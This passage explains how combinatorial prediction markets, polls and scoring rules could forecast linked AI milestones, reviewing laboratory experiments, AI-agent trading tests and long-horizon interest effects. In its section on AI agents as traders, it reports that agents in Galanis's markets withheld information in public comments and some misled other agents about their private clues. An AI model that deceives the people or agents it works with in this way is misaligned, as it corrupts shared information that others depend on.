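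Cook splits total correlation further into contributions from pairs, triples and larger groups, which shows how much pair prices can leave out. In the earlier example, three milestones each have a 50% chance and every pair has a 25% chance. If all three also have a 25% chance of happening together, the pairs contribute nothing and the triple contributes 0.693 nats, because any two outcomes determine the third.

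### Two experts with independent signals

The same calculation can compare ways of combining experts. Take the two experts whose separate signals each imply a 0.70 chance that AI progress is fast, so that together they imply 0.845. The full-information probability that A and B both happen is

0.845 × 0.6975 + 0.155 × 0.0025 = 0.590

Each expert alone would give 0.7 × 0.6975 + 0.3 × 0.0025 = 0.489. Since they report identical distributions, averaging them gives the same result. Repeating this for the other states gives the table.

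| State | Full information (q) | Opening table | Its term q ln(q/p) | Experts' average | Its term q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.5897 | 0.350 | 0.3076 | 0.489 | 0.1104 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.1862 | 0.150 | 0.0403 | 0.171 | 0.0159 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.0690 | 0.050 | 0.0222 | 0.061 | 0.0085 |
| Neither happens | 0.1552 | 0.450 | −0.1652 | 0.279 | −0.0910 |
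| Total, before rounding | 1 | 1 | 0.2048 | 1 | 0.0437 |

The opening table is about 0.205 nats from full information and the average about 0.044, so averaging covers 79% of the distance. (The first figure matches the 0.205 nats of total correlation only by coincidence. To four places, that one is 0.2050.)

In an LMSR on the four states with b = $100, the first expert's trade moves the market from the opening table to the one that begins with 0.489, and the second expert's trade moves it the rest of the way to full information. Under the full-information probabilities, the first trade has an expected profit of $16.11 and the second $4.37. The first expert expects only $6.47 from her trade, because she doesn't yet know that the second signal will agree with hers.

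The ranking of the methods changes if both experts have read the same report.

| Forecast | Distance if the signals are independent | Distance if both read the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening table | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| Average of the experts | 0.044 | 0 |
| Both reports counted as separate evidence | 0 | 0.050 |

Treating one source as two costs slightly more here than treating two sources as one.

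The error split shows what separate markets would add to the problem. Suppose the signals are independent but the prices of A and B have stayed at $0.50 and $0.40, when full information implies 0.776 and 0.659. A planner who multiplies the stale prices is 0.373 nats away:

0.161 for A's price + 0.136 for B's price + 0.076 of total correlation

The joint opening table has the same outdated prices for A and B but is only 0.205 nats from full information. Because it already links the milestones, evidence that both are more likely is little more surprising than evidence about one of them. Under the independent reading, the same evidence amounts to two separate surprises. Total correlation also fell, from 0.205 before the signals to 0.076 after them, because the experts' evidence is about the pace of progress. As the pace becomes less uncertain, each milestone can reveal less about the other.

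### Euclidean distance and the Brier score

Different scoring rules imply different distances. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and the outcome, counting the state that occurred as 1 and every other state as 0. The average loss from reporting p instead of q is then the squared Euclidean distance between them, Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)². Another measure, total variation distance, is the largest error in the price of any possible bet.

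| Right distribution | Forecast | KL divergence | Squared Euclidean distance | Largest error in any bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented table | Right prices for A and B, read as independent | 0.205 | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| Two experts' full information | Opening table | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.29 |
| Two experts' full information | Average of the experts | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| Invented table | "B without A" priced at 0.0001 | 0.262 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

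In the first row, the worst-priced bet is that either both A and B will happen or neither will. It is worth $0.80, but treating A and B as independent gives a price of $0.50.

The measures differ most on the last row, which is the worst forecast by KL divergence and the best by the other two. An error of five cents would hardly matter to a ministry that bets or budgets on broad outcomes, but a price 500 times too low would badly mislead one deciding whether to prepare for "B without A" at all. A practical drawback of KL divergence is that a few confident mistakes can dominate an average over many markets. Galanis found this with AI traders whose combined clues settled the answer, in which case the distance is −ln of the right answer's price. The median price was 0.91, a distance of 0.094 nats, but a minority of badly wrong markets made the average much worse.

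Averaging separate Brier scores for A and B, however, would give the first forecast in the table a perfect result, because both of its marginals are right. Forecasting sites and tournaments that score one question at a time therefore give no credit for understanding how milestones are related.

### Scoring forecasts when nobody knows q

For real AI milestones, nobody can calculate the full-information posterior, because that would require a list of everything the participants know and an agreed way to combine it. Forecasts can only be compared with outcomes, and a market that covers 20 milestones to the end of 2027 will resolve to a single joint outcome.

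The logarithmic score still works because it requires only the market's price for the state that occurred, which a Bayes net can calculate without listing the other states. On average, the gap between two forecasts' scores equals the gap between their distances from q, so they can be compared without knowing q. But one forecast's score doesn't reveal its distance from q. Even a perfect reasoner who reports the invented table expects a score of −1.161, because the outcomes remain uncertain.

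A single comparison also provides very little evidence. This table shows how much higher or lower the correct joint distribution would score than a forecast that assumes independence, in each state.

| Outcome | Its probability | Lead of the right distribution, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.35 | +0.56 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.05 | −1.39 |
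| Neither happens | 0.45 | +0.41 |

The right distribution scores worse in this comparison 20% of the time. Its average lead is 0.205 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 30 independent pairs of milestones, but AI milestones with the same deadline aren't independent.

### How much evidence correlated outcomes carry

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) examines when outcomes can identify the best forecaster if the events are related. If 100 events are perfectly correlated, either all of them happen or none do, so they provide no more evidence than one event. If they instead fall into 20 independent blocks of five, and the events within a block always agree, they provide as much evidence as 20 independent events.

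A hidden cause shared by all the events is harder to deal with. In the paper's example, every event has the same probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, and the events are independent once that probability is fixed. Before anything happens, a perfect forecaster gives each event 1/2, while one rival says 3/4 for everything and another says 1/4. Over many events, the rival who matched the true probability will have an average squared error of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the perfect forecaster and 0.44 for the other rival. The perfect forecaster will therefore almost certainly lose to one of the rivals, and more events make that loss more certain.

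This is the fast-or-slow model of AI progress with slightly different numbers. If most milestones are reached by the end of 2027, the forecasters who gave high probabilities to all of them will look most accurate. Some may have known something about the pace, and others may be optimists. Frongillo and colleagues' results assume that the true probabilities already include everything knowable, in which case the optimists were only lucky. For AI, a sponsor would like to find out, among other things, whether the pace was knowable in advance.

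To describe when selection is possible, Frongillo and colleagues define "block correlation" with two numbers, a block size k (renamed here to avoid confusion with the LMSR's b) and a tolerance c. A set of events has (k, c)-block correlation if each event has a block of at most k events, including itself, such that learning the outcomes of all events outside the block would change its probability by less than c. Events inside the block can change that probability by any amount. In the paper's example of local elections, races in the same state may be closely linked, while a national swing affects all races slightly.

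The guarantee applies to a method called Multiplicative Weights, which picks a winner at random but gives forecasters with better total quadratic scores a much higher chance. With n forecasters, it picks one whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of events is at least

400 k² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

and the events have (k, ε/20)-block correlation. Accuracy means 1 minus the average squared error in the marginal probabilities. The forecasters must also believe that the events have block correlation, and they must avoid reports that would lower their chance of winning whatever the others did.

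The random element reduces the incentive to exaggerate. When only the top score wins the prize, a forecaster who believes 0.5 and knows that her rivals have reported 0.1 and 0.9 can't win by being honest, so she exaggerates. Under Multiplicative Weights, she gains so little by exaggerating that her best report stays close to her real belief. An LMSR avoids the problem if traders keep their profits, but a contest that pays only the top of a leaderboard, as SciCast's did, can restore the incentive to exaggerate.

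The guarantee requires far more events than AI milestones could supply. With ten forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs about 295,000 events if they are almost independent, and 7.4 million if they are correlated in blocks of five. Even then, a tolerance of 0.1 would allow the winner to be wrong by 32 percentage points on every event if the best forecaster was perfect. The bound is conservative, because blocks of five events that always agree should need five times as many events, not 25 times. Frongillo and colleagues say they don't know how far block correlation is necessary.

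The condition on c is a more basic obstacle. With ε = 0.1, it requires that events outside a milestone's block shift its probability by less than half a percentage point. In the invented table, learning about A alone shifts B by 30 points. If one pace of progress drives every milestone, each milestone's block has to contain nearly all the other milestones, and the guarantee is of no use.

Scoring the joint forecast helps because, in the example with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, a forecaster can report an even mixture of the two possibilities instead of an independent 1/2 for every event. Her probability for any state is then at least half of the lucky rival's, so her logarithmic score never trails the rival's by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 20 events, a forecaster who reported independent halves would expect to trail by 2.6 nats, and the unlucky rival would expect to trail by 11. Frongillo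 and colleagues note that, for m events, comparing whole joint distributions seems to require 2^m probabilities from each forecaster. A combinatorial market already stores a joint distribution, so it can be scored this way without asking anyone to list all those probabilities.

A sponsor who scores milestones one at a time can at least avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Contracts for 50%, 60% and 80% on the Remote Labor Index would give one underlying result three times the weight of milestone B. Frongillo and colleagues suggest averaging within each block of related milestones first, so that large blocks don't dominate.

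They also point out that some of the difficulty disappears when forecasters see each outcome before they predict the next. The logarithmic score makes this easy, because ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B | A). If A happens in March, the sponsor can score the price of A then and the updated price of B later. An optimist who was merely lucky about the pace of progress gains less from the second forecast, since everyone else has learned from the first outcome. But a milestone that fails is settled only at its deadline, so if neither A nor B has happened by the end of 2027, forecasters learn both outcomes on the same day.

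## Laboratory tests against the full-information benchmark

Experimenters can calculate the full-information posterior in the laboratory because they hand out all the evidence, which nobody can do for real AI milestones. Most of these experiments used students, and the events were draws from urns, coin flips or the values of invented assets. The experiments can show how well a trading method combines evidence, but not whether anybody has useful evidence about AI.

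The most direct test of a combinatorial market was done during planning for the Policy Analysis Market, when its designers had to choose a trading method. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009) published the test as *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, though Ledyard had already described it in his chapter of *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006).

### Three people with 8 states, six people with 256

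The researchers described a set of possible urns to all participants. Each ball in an urn listed an outcome for every event, such as "A happens, B doesn't, C happens". The smaller version of the experiment had three events, six possible urns and three participants. The larger one had eight events, 40,320 possible urns and six participants.

In each trial, the researchers picked an urn at random, drew ten balls from it, and showed each participant only some of the outcomes on each ball. With three events, one person saw the outcomes for A and B, another for B and C, and another for A and C. The design imitates regional experts with overlapping knowledge, such as one who follows Iraq and Iran and another who follows Iran and Syria. The knowledge of specialists in AI milestones probably overlaps in much the same way.

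Each person could in principle use her own observations to work out which urns were likely, and from that the probability of every state. The researchers did the same calculation with the complete balls to get the full-information posterior. After trading ended, they drew 100 new balls, and each contract paid $1 times the share of those balls that matched it. If 12 of the 100 balls showed all three events happening, a contract on that state paid 12 cents.

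These markets were very thin, with six people for 256 states, or 0.023 people per state (the chapter prints 0.0325). The smaller version had 0.375. In earlier experiments with ordinary assets, order books had trouble settling on a price even with 12 traders and three states, or four people per state. Each group also had less than three seconds per price, because trials lasted twelve minutes and eight events need 255 separate prices.

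The researchers compared four methods:

- **Individuals alone.** Each person reported probabilities, earned a score for accuracy and learned nothing from the others.
- **Order books.** Each event had two contracts, one that paid if it happened and one that paid if it didn't.
- **A call market.** People submitted bids, including conditional ones, and a program matched them in up to five rounds.
- **A market scoring rule.** People changed one shared forecast, as in Hanson's design, and could make conditional bets.

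Each result was measured by its KL divergence from the full-information posterior and compared with three benchmarks. The first gave every state the same probability. The second was the prior, the forecast of someone who knew about the urns but had seen no balls. The third and most demanding was the forecast of a perfect reasoner who had seen only one person's share of the data.

| Method | Three people, three events | Six people, eight events | Results plotted |
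|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals alone | Two-thirds beat the prior, but fewer than 5% matched a perfect reasoner with the same data | Better than equal probabilities, worse than the prior | 72 and 144 reports |
| Order books | Mostly worse than individuals | Mostly worse than individuals | 24 and 18 trials |
| Call market | Better than individuals and order books | No improvement | 22 and 12 trials |
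| Market scoring rule | Some improvement | Clear improvement | 8 and 17 trials |

The order books did worse than the individuals in all but about the best 15% of trials. Ledyard concludes that a sponsor would have done better by asking one randomly chosen participant for her opinion. Participants traded very little, so the prices never settled.

The market scoring rule did best with eight events, but no method got as close to the full-information benchmark as a perfect reasoner would have with only one person's data. People lost more by misreading their own evidence than they gained from everyone else's. Their errors are understandable, since they had twelve minutes to compare 40,320 urns. A computer could compare them almost instantly, so simple software might have improved every method in the test. Such software would help less with AI milestones, because nobody can give it a list of the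 possible worlds and their probabilities.

Ledyard's chapter reports 24 trials of each method with three events and 36 with eight events, but its charts plot fewer. They show only eight trials of the market scoring rule with three events, so the evidence that this method helps in small markets is slight.

Shorter accounts of the experiment sound more favourable. In 2003, Polk and colleagues reported that both combinatorial methods had outperformed separate markets, but the call market did so only with three events. Hanson later wrote that laboratory experiments had "confirmed feasibility and accuracy" for combinatorial markets. The tests support feasibility, since six people produced 255 prices in twelve minutes, but they support accuracy only in comparison with the other methods.

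The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the order books, which offered contracts only on single events. The charts label the order-book results "independent", so the joint forecast apparently came from multiplying the prices. A forecast made this way always has an error of at least the total correlation between the events, however well people trade. The test therefore can't separate the error caused by thin trading from the error caused by the lack of contracts on combinations of events.

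### Order books against an iterated poll

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, avoided this problem by giving the order book a contract on every state. They also tested a method without trading.

Their groups consisted of three Caltech students. In the simpler version, the experimenters chose at random between a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Each student saw between two and four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. Suppose the students saw one head in two flips, two heads in three, and two heads in four. Perfect reasoners would give heads probabilities of 0.32, 0.35 and 0.34, which average 0.34. A perfect reasoner who saw all nine flips would give a probability of 0.38.

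The harder version had three coins, which landed heads 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. The 20% coin and one of the 40% coins landed the same way on two-thirds of flips. The students didn't know which coin was which, and each saw three, five or seven flips of all three coins together. Each joint flip had eight possible results, so the group had to agree on eight probabilities.

Each group used two of four methods, for eight periods each. The methods were an order book (double auction), parimutuel betting, a market scoring rule and an iterated poll, also known as the Delphi method. In the poll, everyone reported a full set of probabilities, saw the group's average and reported again, for five rounds. Each person then received the same payment, based on the logarithmic score of the final average.

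| Method | Mean error, 2 states | Mean error, 8 states | Periods that beat the prior, 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0% |
| Parimutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 | 4% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 25% |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 31% |

These figures come from slides for an April 2008 talk. The version published in 2010, *Prediction Markets*, also concludes that the iterated poll outperforms the double auction when information is complex.

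With two states, the order book and the poll were practically tied, and none of the differences between methods was statistically significant at the 5% level. With eight states, both the poll (p < 0.001) and the market scoring rule (p = 0.002) beat the order book. The poll's lead over the market scoring rule could easily be due to chance (p = 0.324). Each method's 32 periods came from only four groups, so one confused group could affect a quarter of that method's results.

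The slides describe the errors as Euclidean distances, but with two states they are twice the average error in the probability of heads that another slide reports. Adding up the absolute errors would give that result. Under either measure, the order book was less accurate with eight states than pricing every state at $0.125 would have been.

The probability that all three coins land tails is 0.32 whichever coin is which, so no evidence could justify any other price. Yet with eight states, no possible set of flips could support the students' final forecast in any period under any method. Forecasts also moved as if the evidence had pointed the opposite way in 13 of 32 periods with the order book, 7 with the market scoring rule and 3 with the poll.

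### Why the poll did well

One of the four explanations Healy and colleagues offer is that everyone's pay in the poll depends on the same final average, so nobody gains by misleading the group. They also counted the people who moved away from the full-information answer and later towards it, which may be a sign of bluffing. They found 14 with the order book, 12 with parimutuel betting, 5 with the market scoring rule and 3 with the poll.

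The experimenters gave people a reason to take part in the poll and the market scoring rule by subsidising both, at a cost of 35 cents per person per period with eight states. In parimutuel betting, where one person's gain is another's loss, nobody traded in 9 of the 32 periods.

Traders' limited attention was another problem for the order book. When the number of contracts rose from two to eight, trades fell from 5.0 to 2.6 a minute. The two busiest contracts attracted 46% of trades, and the two quietest attracted 8%. Traders missed easy profits, such as those available on the contract for three tails. In the poll, by contrast, each person had to consider every state.

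Averaging limits how much one person's bad report can harm the group's forecast. With eight states, the last individual report in the poll was worse than average in 21 periods, but the group's forecast was worse than average in only 8. A market scoring rule uses the last report as the forecast, so averaging does not reduce the error from a careless final trade.

Some of the poor reports in the poll may have been deliberate, because the poll rewards an accurate average rather than honest individual reports. If two people report 0.30 for heads and the third correctly believes 0.38, she can bring the average to 0.38 only by reporting 0.54. The poll also has equilibria in which people report almost nothing useful because they don't expect useful reports from the others.

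The poll's advantages would shrink in a large forecast of AI milestones. To cover 20 milestones, each respondent would have to give 1,048,575 probabilities and revise them in every round. In a combinatorial market, a trader could edit only P(B | A). The poll's incentives also weaken as the group grows. Each report has a third of the weight in a group of three but a thousandth in a group of 1,000, so most members could do no work and collect nearly the same payment. At the same stakes, paying the full score to 1,000 people would cost the sponsor 1,000 times as much as paying it once, as an LMSR does.

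The two Caltech experiments also differed in how participants received evidence. Healy's students all saw the same kind of evidence and could each form a view of the whole problem alone, while Ledyard's students saw evidence about only some of the events, like the grader and the engineer in the running example. Averaging gives specialists' evidence too little weight, and Ledyard's 256-state test didn't include an iterated poll, so it is unclear whether a poll would also perform best with specialists.

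For a panel of three or four experts and two or three milestones, the evidence supports an iterated poll at least as much as a market. A ministry could run such a poll on A and B in an afternoon.

### Markets and polls with simpler questions

Order books do much better when everyone trades the same asset. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave people different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's exact value. Prices from a continuous double auction were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of individual forecasts, and more accurate than prices from a call market.

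This fits with Healy's two-state result, where the order book had the lowest average error. With one asset, traders don't have to divide their attention, and they can learn about the same number from every trade. This experiment resembles a busy contract on a single famous milestone, but not a contract on one of 256 combinations.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes a much larger experiment, a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The organisers randomly assigned people to prediction markets that used order books or to prediction polls. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons.

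The ranking changed when the researchers gave more weight in the polls to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the results for systematic over- or underconfidence. Polls of people working in teams then beat the markets. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is also when a planner would most want a forecast of an AI milestone.

Those corrections depend on a track record. After a year of geopolitical questions, an organiser knows who has forecast well and how far to adjust the average. A new panel on AI milestones would have few resolved questions to learn from, and several of those might have depended on the same shift in the pace of progress. The tournament also compared forecasts of individual events, so it doesn't show which method better captures the links between events.

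Who participates may matter more than whether they use a market or a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared groups of elite forecasters with groups of less skilled forecasters three times as large. The elite groups did much better in both markets and polls, and their advantage was much larger than the difference between the two methods. A sponsor with a limited budget might therefore do better to recruit people who know freelance work or AI research well than to build a more elaborate market.

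### How much private information reaches the price

A sponsor subsidises a market mainly to get information that isn't public, but prices in laboratory markets miss much of it. In 2021, Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies. According to Galanis's summary, prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

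Markets can fail completely to aggregate information when each piece is known to only one trader. In an experiment by Shachat and Srinivasan (2011), eight people traded an asset for nine periods, and a new clue about its value arrived after each of the first eight. Everyone saw each clue in one version, while in another the clues went privately to one trader after another. The private clues had no effect on prices, which settled at levels that reflected the traders' habits. Shachat and Srinivasan call these outcomes "informational price cascades".

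The private version closely resembles AI milestone markets, where a grader may be the only trader who has seen a new set of trial results. If her purchase looks the same as any other, the other traders have no reason to follow it. An automated market maker guarantees that her trade moves the price, but another trader may move it back.

Listing a contract for every state doesn't solve the problem either. In theory, a complete market reveals everything its traders know if they reason perfectly. In an early experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, markets with a contract on every state pooled private information, as the theory predicts, while some other markets failed to. But *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, reports tests of complete markets in which evidence was divided among traders in a more complex way, and found little sign that prices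 combined it. In some situations they tested, all the traders held the same beliefs about the contracts' values, so nobody could learn from a disagreement.

Later tests of Plott and Sunder's simpler, single-asset markets are not reassuring. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several experiments that used variants of these markets and reported substantial mispricing.

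Most of these experiments have the same problem. A price reflects private evidence only if someone trades on it and the other traders work out what the trade means. Subsidies and automated market makers encourage trading, but traders still have to infer the evidence behind each other's trades.

### AI agents as traders

AI agents could supply a lot of trading, since they can watch thousands of combinations at once without getting bored. Their cost is also becoming low enough for the small profits in combinatorial markets to cover. Qian made 43,074 calls to Claude Opus 4.8, and the whole project cost $138.76, or about a third of a cent per call. In the earlier example, correcting P(B | A) when A has only a 1% chance was worth 2.6 cents, enough for about eight such calls. However, in most of these calls an agent only had to choose one of 16 positions after reading what each would pay, and answers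 averaged around 50 tokens (pieces of words). Researching a real milestone would cost far more.

Agents may also be better than students at interpreting their own evidence. Fewer than 5% of the individual reports in Ledyard's three-event test matched what a perfect reasoner would have inferred from the same data. When Qian gave each of three agents one of three coin flips, their average answers were exactly right. Qian's task was much easier than comparing urns, so better reasoning doesn't explain all of the difference.

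Traders in a market must also infer what others know. Galanis tested this in January 2026 with 1,772 markets, each with three AI agents. Each agent received private clues and traded a yes-or-no contract with an LMSR. Together, the three agents' clues determined the answer. The agents could always trade, and the program showed them how each possible trade would change the price, so they didn't need to do the market maker's arithmetic. A wrong final price therefore most likely meant that the agents had failed to learn from one another.

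The markets had four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, each agent had to reason about only one other agent's clue. The hardest was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle. In the classic version, three people can see each other's faces but not their own, and they hear that at least one face is dirty. Someone who sees two clean faces knows immediately that hers is dirty. If she sees one dirty face, she has to wait to see whether its owner reacts. If she sees two, she has to think about how each of those two people would interpret the other's silence.

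| Difficulty | Median probability on the right answer, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Easy and medium | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

A probability of 0.50 on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin flip. Every contract in the test was separable, so perfectly rational traders would have reached the right answer at all four levels. People have similar trouble. In experiments, most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think.

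Several obvious remedies made no significant difference. Galanis let some agents post public comments, extended some markets from three rounds to six or nine, and told some agents to plan for future profits. In another 1,728 markets, agents first read a summary of what had worked in the earlier markets, but their prices were no more accurate.

One reason communication didn't help is that the agents held back information. In 99% of markets, they wrote less on average in their public comments than in their private notes, and some misled the others about their clues. Theory predicts that self-interested traders will sometimes withhold information, but these agents had no consistent plan for profiting from it. They tended to reveal more in rounds three and six even when the market had nine rounds, as if they thought it was about to end.

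The January test used mostly small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. More capable teams did better, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with a price close to certainty on the wrong answer. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. These newer models pooled their clues more often than the January models at the three easier levels but failed about as often at the hardest one.

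The newer models' failures at the hardest level were less harmful, however, because their markets tended to finish near 0.5, while many of the older models' markets had finished close to the wrong answer. If the answer is yes, a price of $0.01 is 4.6 nats from the truth and a price of $0.50 is 0.7 nats from it.

Models have improved considerably since April, so the results may already understate what agents can do. The experiment also provides little evidence of how often real markets require such deep reasoning. A grader who buys contracts on A because of good trial results sends a simple message, the kind the models handled well. Problems are more likely when a trader has to work out why nobody has traded, or when several people's evidence makes sense only when combined.

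Agents can sometimes combine that kind of evidence if they see all of it. In one of Qian's tests, one agent saw a random coin flip and another saw a clue that was meaningless without it, so neither could predict the outcome alone. A single agent that saw both clues gained 0.62 nats of information out of a possible 0.69. Giving the evidence to one capable model may therefore work better than having several models infer it from prices. However, experts would have to hand over their evidence, whereas a market pays them to use it without having to disclose it.

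### Copies that make the same mistakes

A sponsor could fill an empty market with 1,000 copies of one model, but the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that forecasters' errors are all about the same size, cancel out on average over many questions, and have a correlation of ρ between any two forecasters. The average of n forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

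independent forecasts. The correlations in the table are invented.

| Correlation between errors | 3 copies | 10 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 copies of a forecaster provide only about as much information as two independent forecasters. In a market, the copies would also make a contract look heavily traded. A planner who saw 1,000 accounts trading near the same price might mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

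A market does give people a reason to correct a shared mistake. Suppose P(B | A) should be 0.7 in the running example, but the copies all believe it is 0.9. In an LMSR with b = $100, one copy moves the price to 0.9 and the rest see no reason to change it. A trader who knows the correct value can expect to make $7.68 by moving the price to 0.7, but she must put up $25.13 as collateral. The copies may then push the price back up to 0.9. That gives her another chance to profit, but the forecast is wrong until she trades again. If every active trader uses the same model, nobody corrects the price.

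Copies of a model are more useful when they have different evidence, because a second copy with the same clue adds nothing. Eight of the twelve teams in Galanis's main experiment consisted of three copies of one model, and at the easier levels the median market still found the right answer because each copy had its own clue. Qian put two copies with the same information in a betting market and expected them to finish with equal wealth, but they didn't. A trader's winnings over 40 rounds can therefore be a poor measure of how much information the trader has, even when the experimenter controls that amount.

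Using models from several companies would help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but it would not give the agents private evidence. In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each agent a clue that the others lack, whereas agents trading on real AI milestones would mostly read the same public reports. They could keep the price of B consistent with the price of A and correct careless bets on obscure combinations, but they couldn't discover the results of an unpublished trial unless the grader traded on them herself or gave them to an agent to trade on.

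## Long horizons, disputed outcomes and insiders in markets on AI milestones

Laboratory markets end within minutes and the experimenter knows the outcome, but a contract on an AI milestone may take years to pay out, and somebody then has to judge whether the milestone happened.

### Money tied up until the deadline

At 4% interest, $1 paid in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵ = $0.82 today. A trader who gives a milestone a 90% chance, and earns nothing on her stake while she waits, will pay at most 0.9 × $0.82 = $0.74 for the contract. A planner who reads that price as a probability will get 74%, which is 16 points below the trader's estimate.

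Sellers face the same delay. Someone who sells at $0.74 has to set aside the other $0.26 until the contract settles. If she also thinks the chance is 90%, a bet against the milestone is worth only 0.1 × $0.82 = $0.08 to her, so she won't sell below $0.92. Traders who think the chance is 90% therefore have no reason to trade between $0.74 and $0.92, and a price that starts in that range can stay there.

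*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who expects to make 10 cents on a contract that costs 50 cents. Over five years, that is a return of about 3.7% a year, less than a safe bond paying 4%.

The delay also pulls prices towards 50%, according to a model by the economist Werner Antweiler. At a price of 20 cents, a bet on the event ties up 20 cents and a bet against it ties up 80. Correcting a price that is two cents too low therefore returns 10%, while correcting one that is two cents too high returns only 2.5%. As a result, unlikely events tend to stay overpriced, and almost every detailed combination in a market on many milestones is unlikely. On the former exchange Intrade, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents when settlement was more than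 100 days away.

The delay before payout distorts conditional probabilities less than individual prices. If it cuts every price by the same factor, "A and B" costs $0.29 instead of $0.35 and A costs $0.41 instead of $0.50, but their ratio, the probability of B given A, is still 0.7. The discounts don't cancel when the contracts pay on different dates.

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. Few long markets have both started and settled since these payments began, so Maresca used AI agents to simulate their effect.

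The experiment had 400 markets, split equally between horizons of four days and two years, each with and without interest. Each market had ten copies of GPT-5.2 with $10,000 each. They saw random draws from an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%, and traded on an order book for ten rounds. They could put their remaining cash into a safe asset that earned 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%.

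| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer horizon added 0.72 points of error, and interest removed about 83% of that, though the percentage is imprecise because the effect was so small. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted an error of about 6 points. Maresca suggests that the Intrade figures are larger partly because distant events are harder to predict, whereas these agents had equally good information at both horizons.

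The effect on participation may matter more, since a market with more money in it is harder to distort. But the traders were AI agents betting on one event at a time, and Maresca had dropped the cautious ones after a pilot because they rarely traded. The delay could do more harm when traders have to split the same capital among hundreds of combinations.

Interest at 4% also won't satisfy everyone. Someone who expects AI shares to return 20% a year values $1 in five years at $0.40, so without interest she would pay only $0.36 for a contract with a 90% chance of paying $1. The people most confident about AI milestones may expect the highest returns from other investments. Hanson's proposal to pay winners in index-fund shares would help them more than interest would, especially if the fund held AI companies.

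### When a milestone changes what money is worth

Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance, and a dollar would be worth half as much to the winner if it happened. Traders weigh each outcome by what money is worth in it, so the contract trades near

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11

Suppose a dollar is worth m times as much if an event happens as it is if the event doesn't. If the event has probability p, its price is pm / (pm + 1 − p), ignoring the time delay.

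| Value of a dollar if the event happens (m) | Price of a 20% event |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.33 |
| 1 | $0.20 |
| 0.5 | $0.11 |
| 0.1 | $0.02 |
| 0 | $0 |

The last row covers human extinction and any other outcome in which nobody could collect. A contract that pays on such an outcome is worthless whether the risk is 1% or 90%, so its price doesn't measure the risk.

The problem is probably small for milestones like A and B. A high score on a freelance benchmark would not by itself halve the value of a dollar. Traders' needs would also differ. The illustrator who loses her commissions would need money more, but a shareholder in an AI company might need it less, so they would tend to push the price in opposite directions. Anyone with enough capital who values money equally whether or not the milestone is reached can profit by moving the price back towards the probability.

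However, the milestones that worry planners most are also the most likely to change everyone's finances at once, which would leave few people able to take the other side of a hedge. Hedging is also becoming more common. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* quotes Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers as saying that prediction markets are becoming an integral part of how many investors manage risk. Hedgers add trading that a thin market needs, but they will accept prices above or below the probability to get the protection they want.

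In a combinatorial market, the distortion depends on which outcomes change the value of money. If a dollar is worth half as much whenever A happens, the price of A in the invented table falls from $0.50 to $0.33, but P(B | A) stays at 0.7. If a dollar loses half its value only when both milestones arrive, the prices imply that P(B | A) is 0.54, and a ministry relying on them would underestimate the link between the two milestones.

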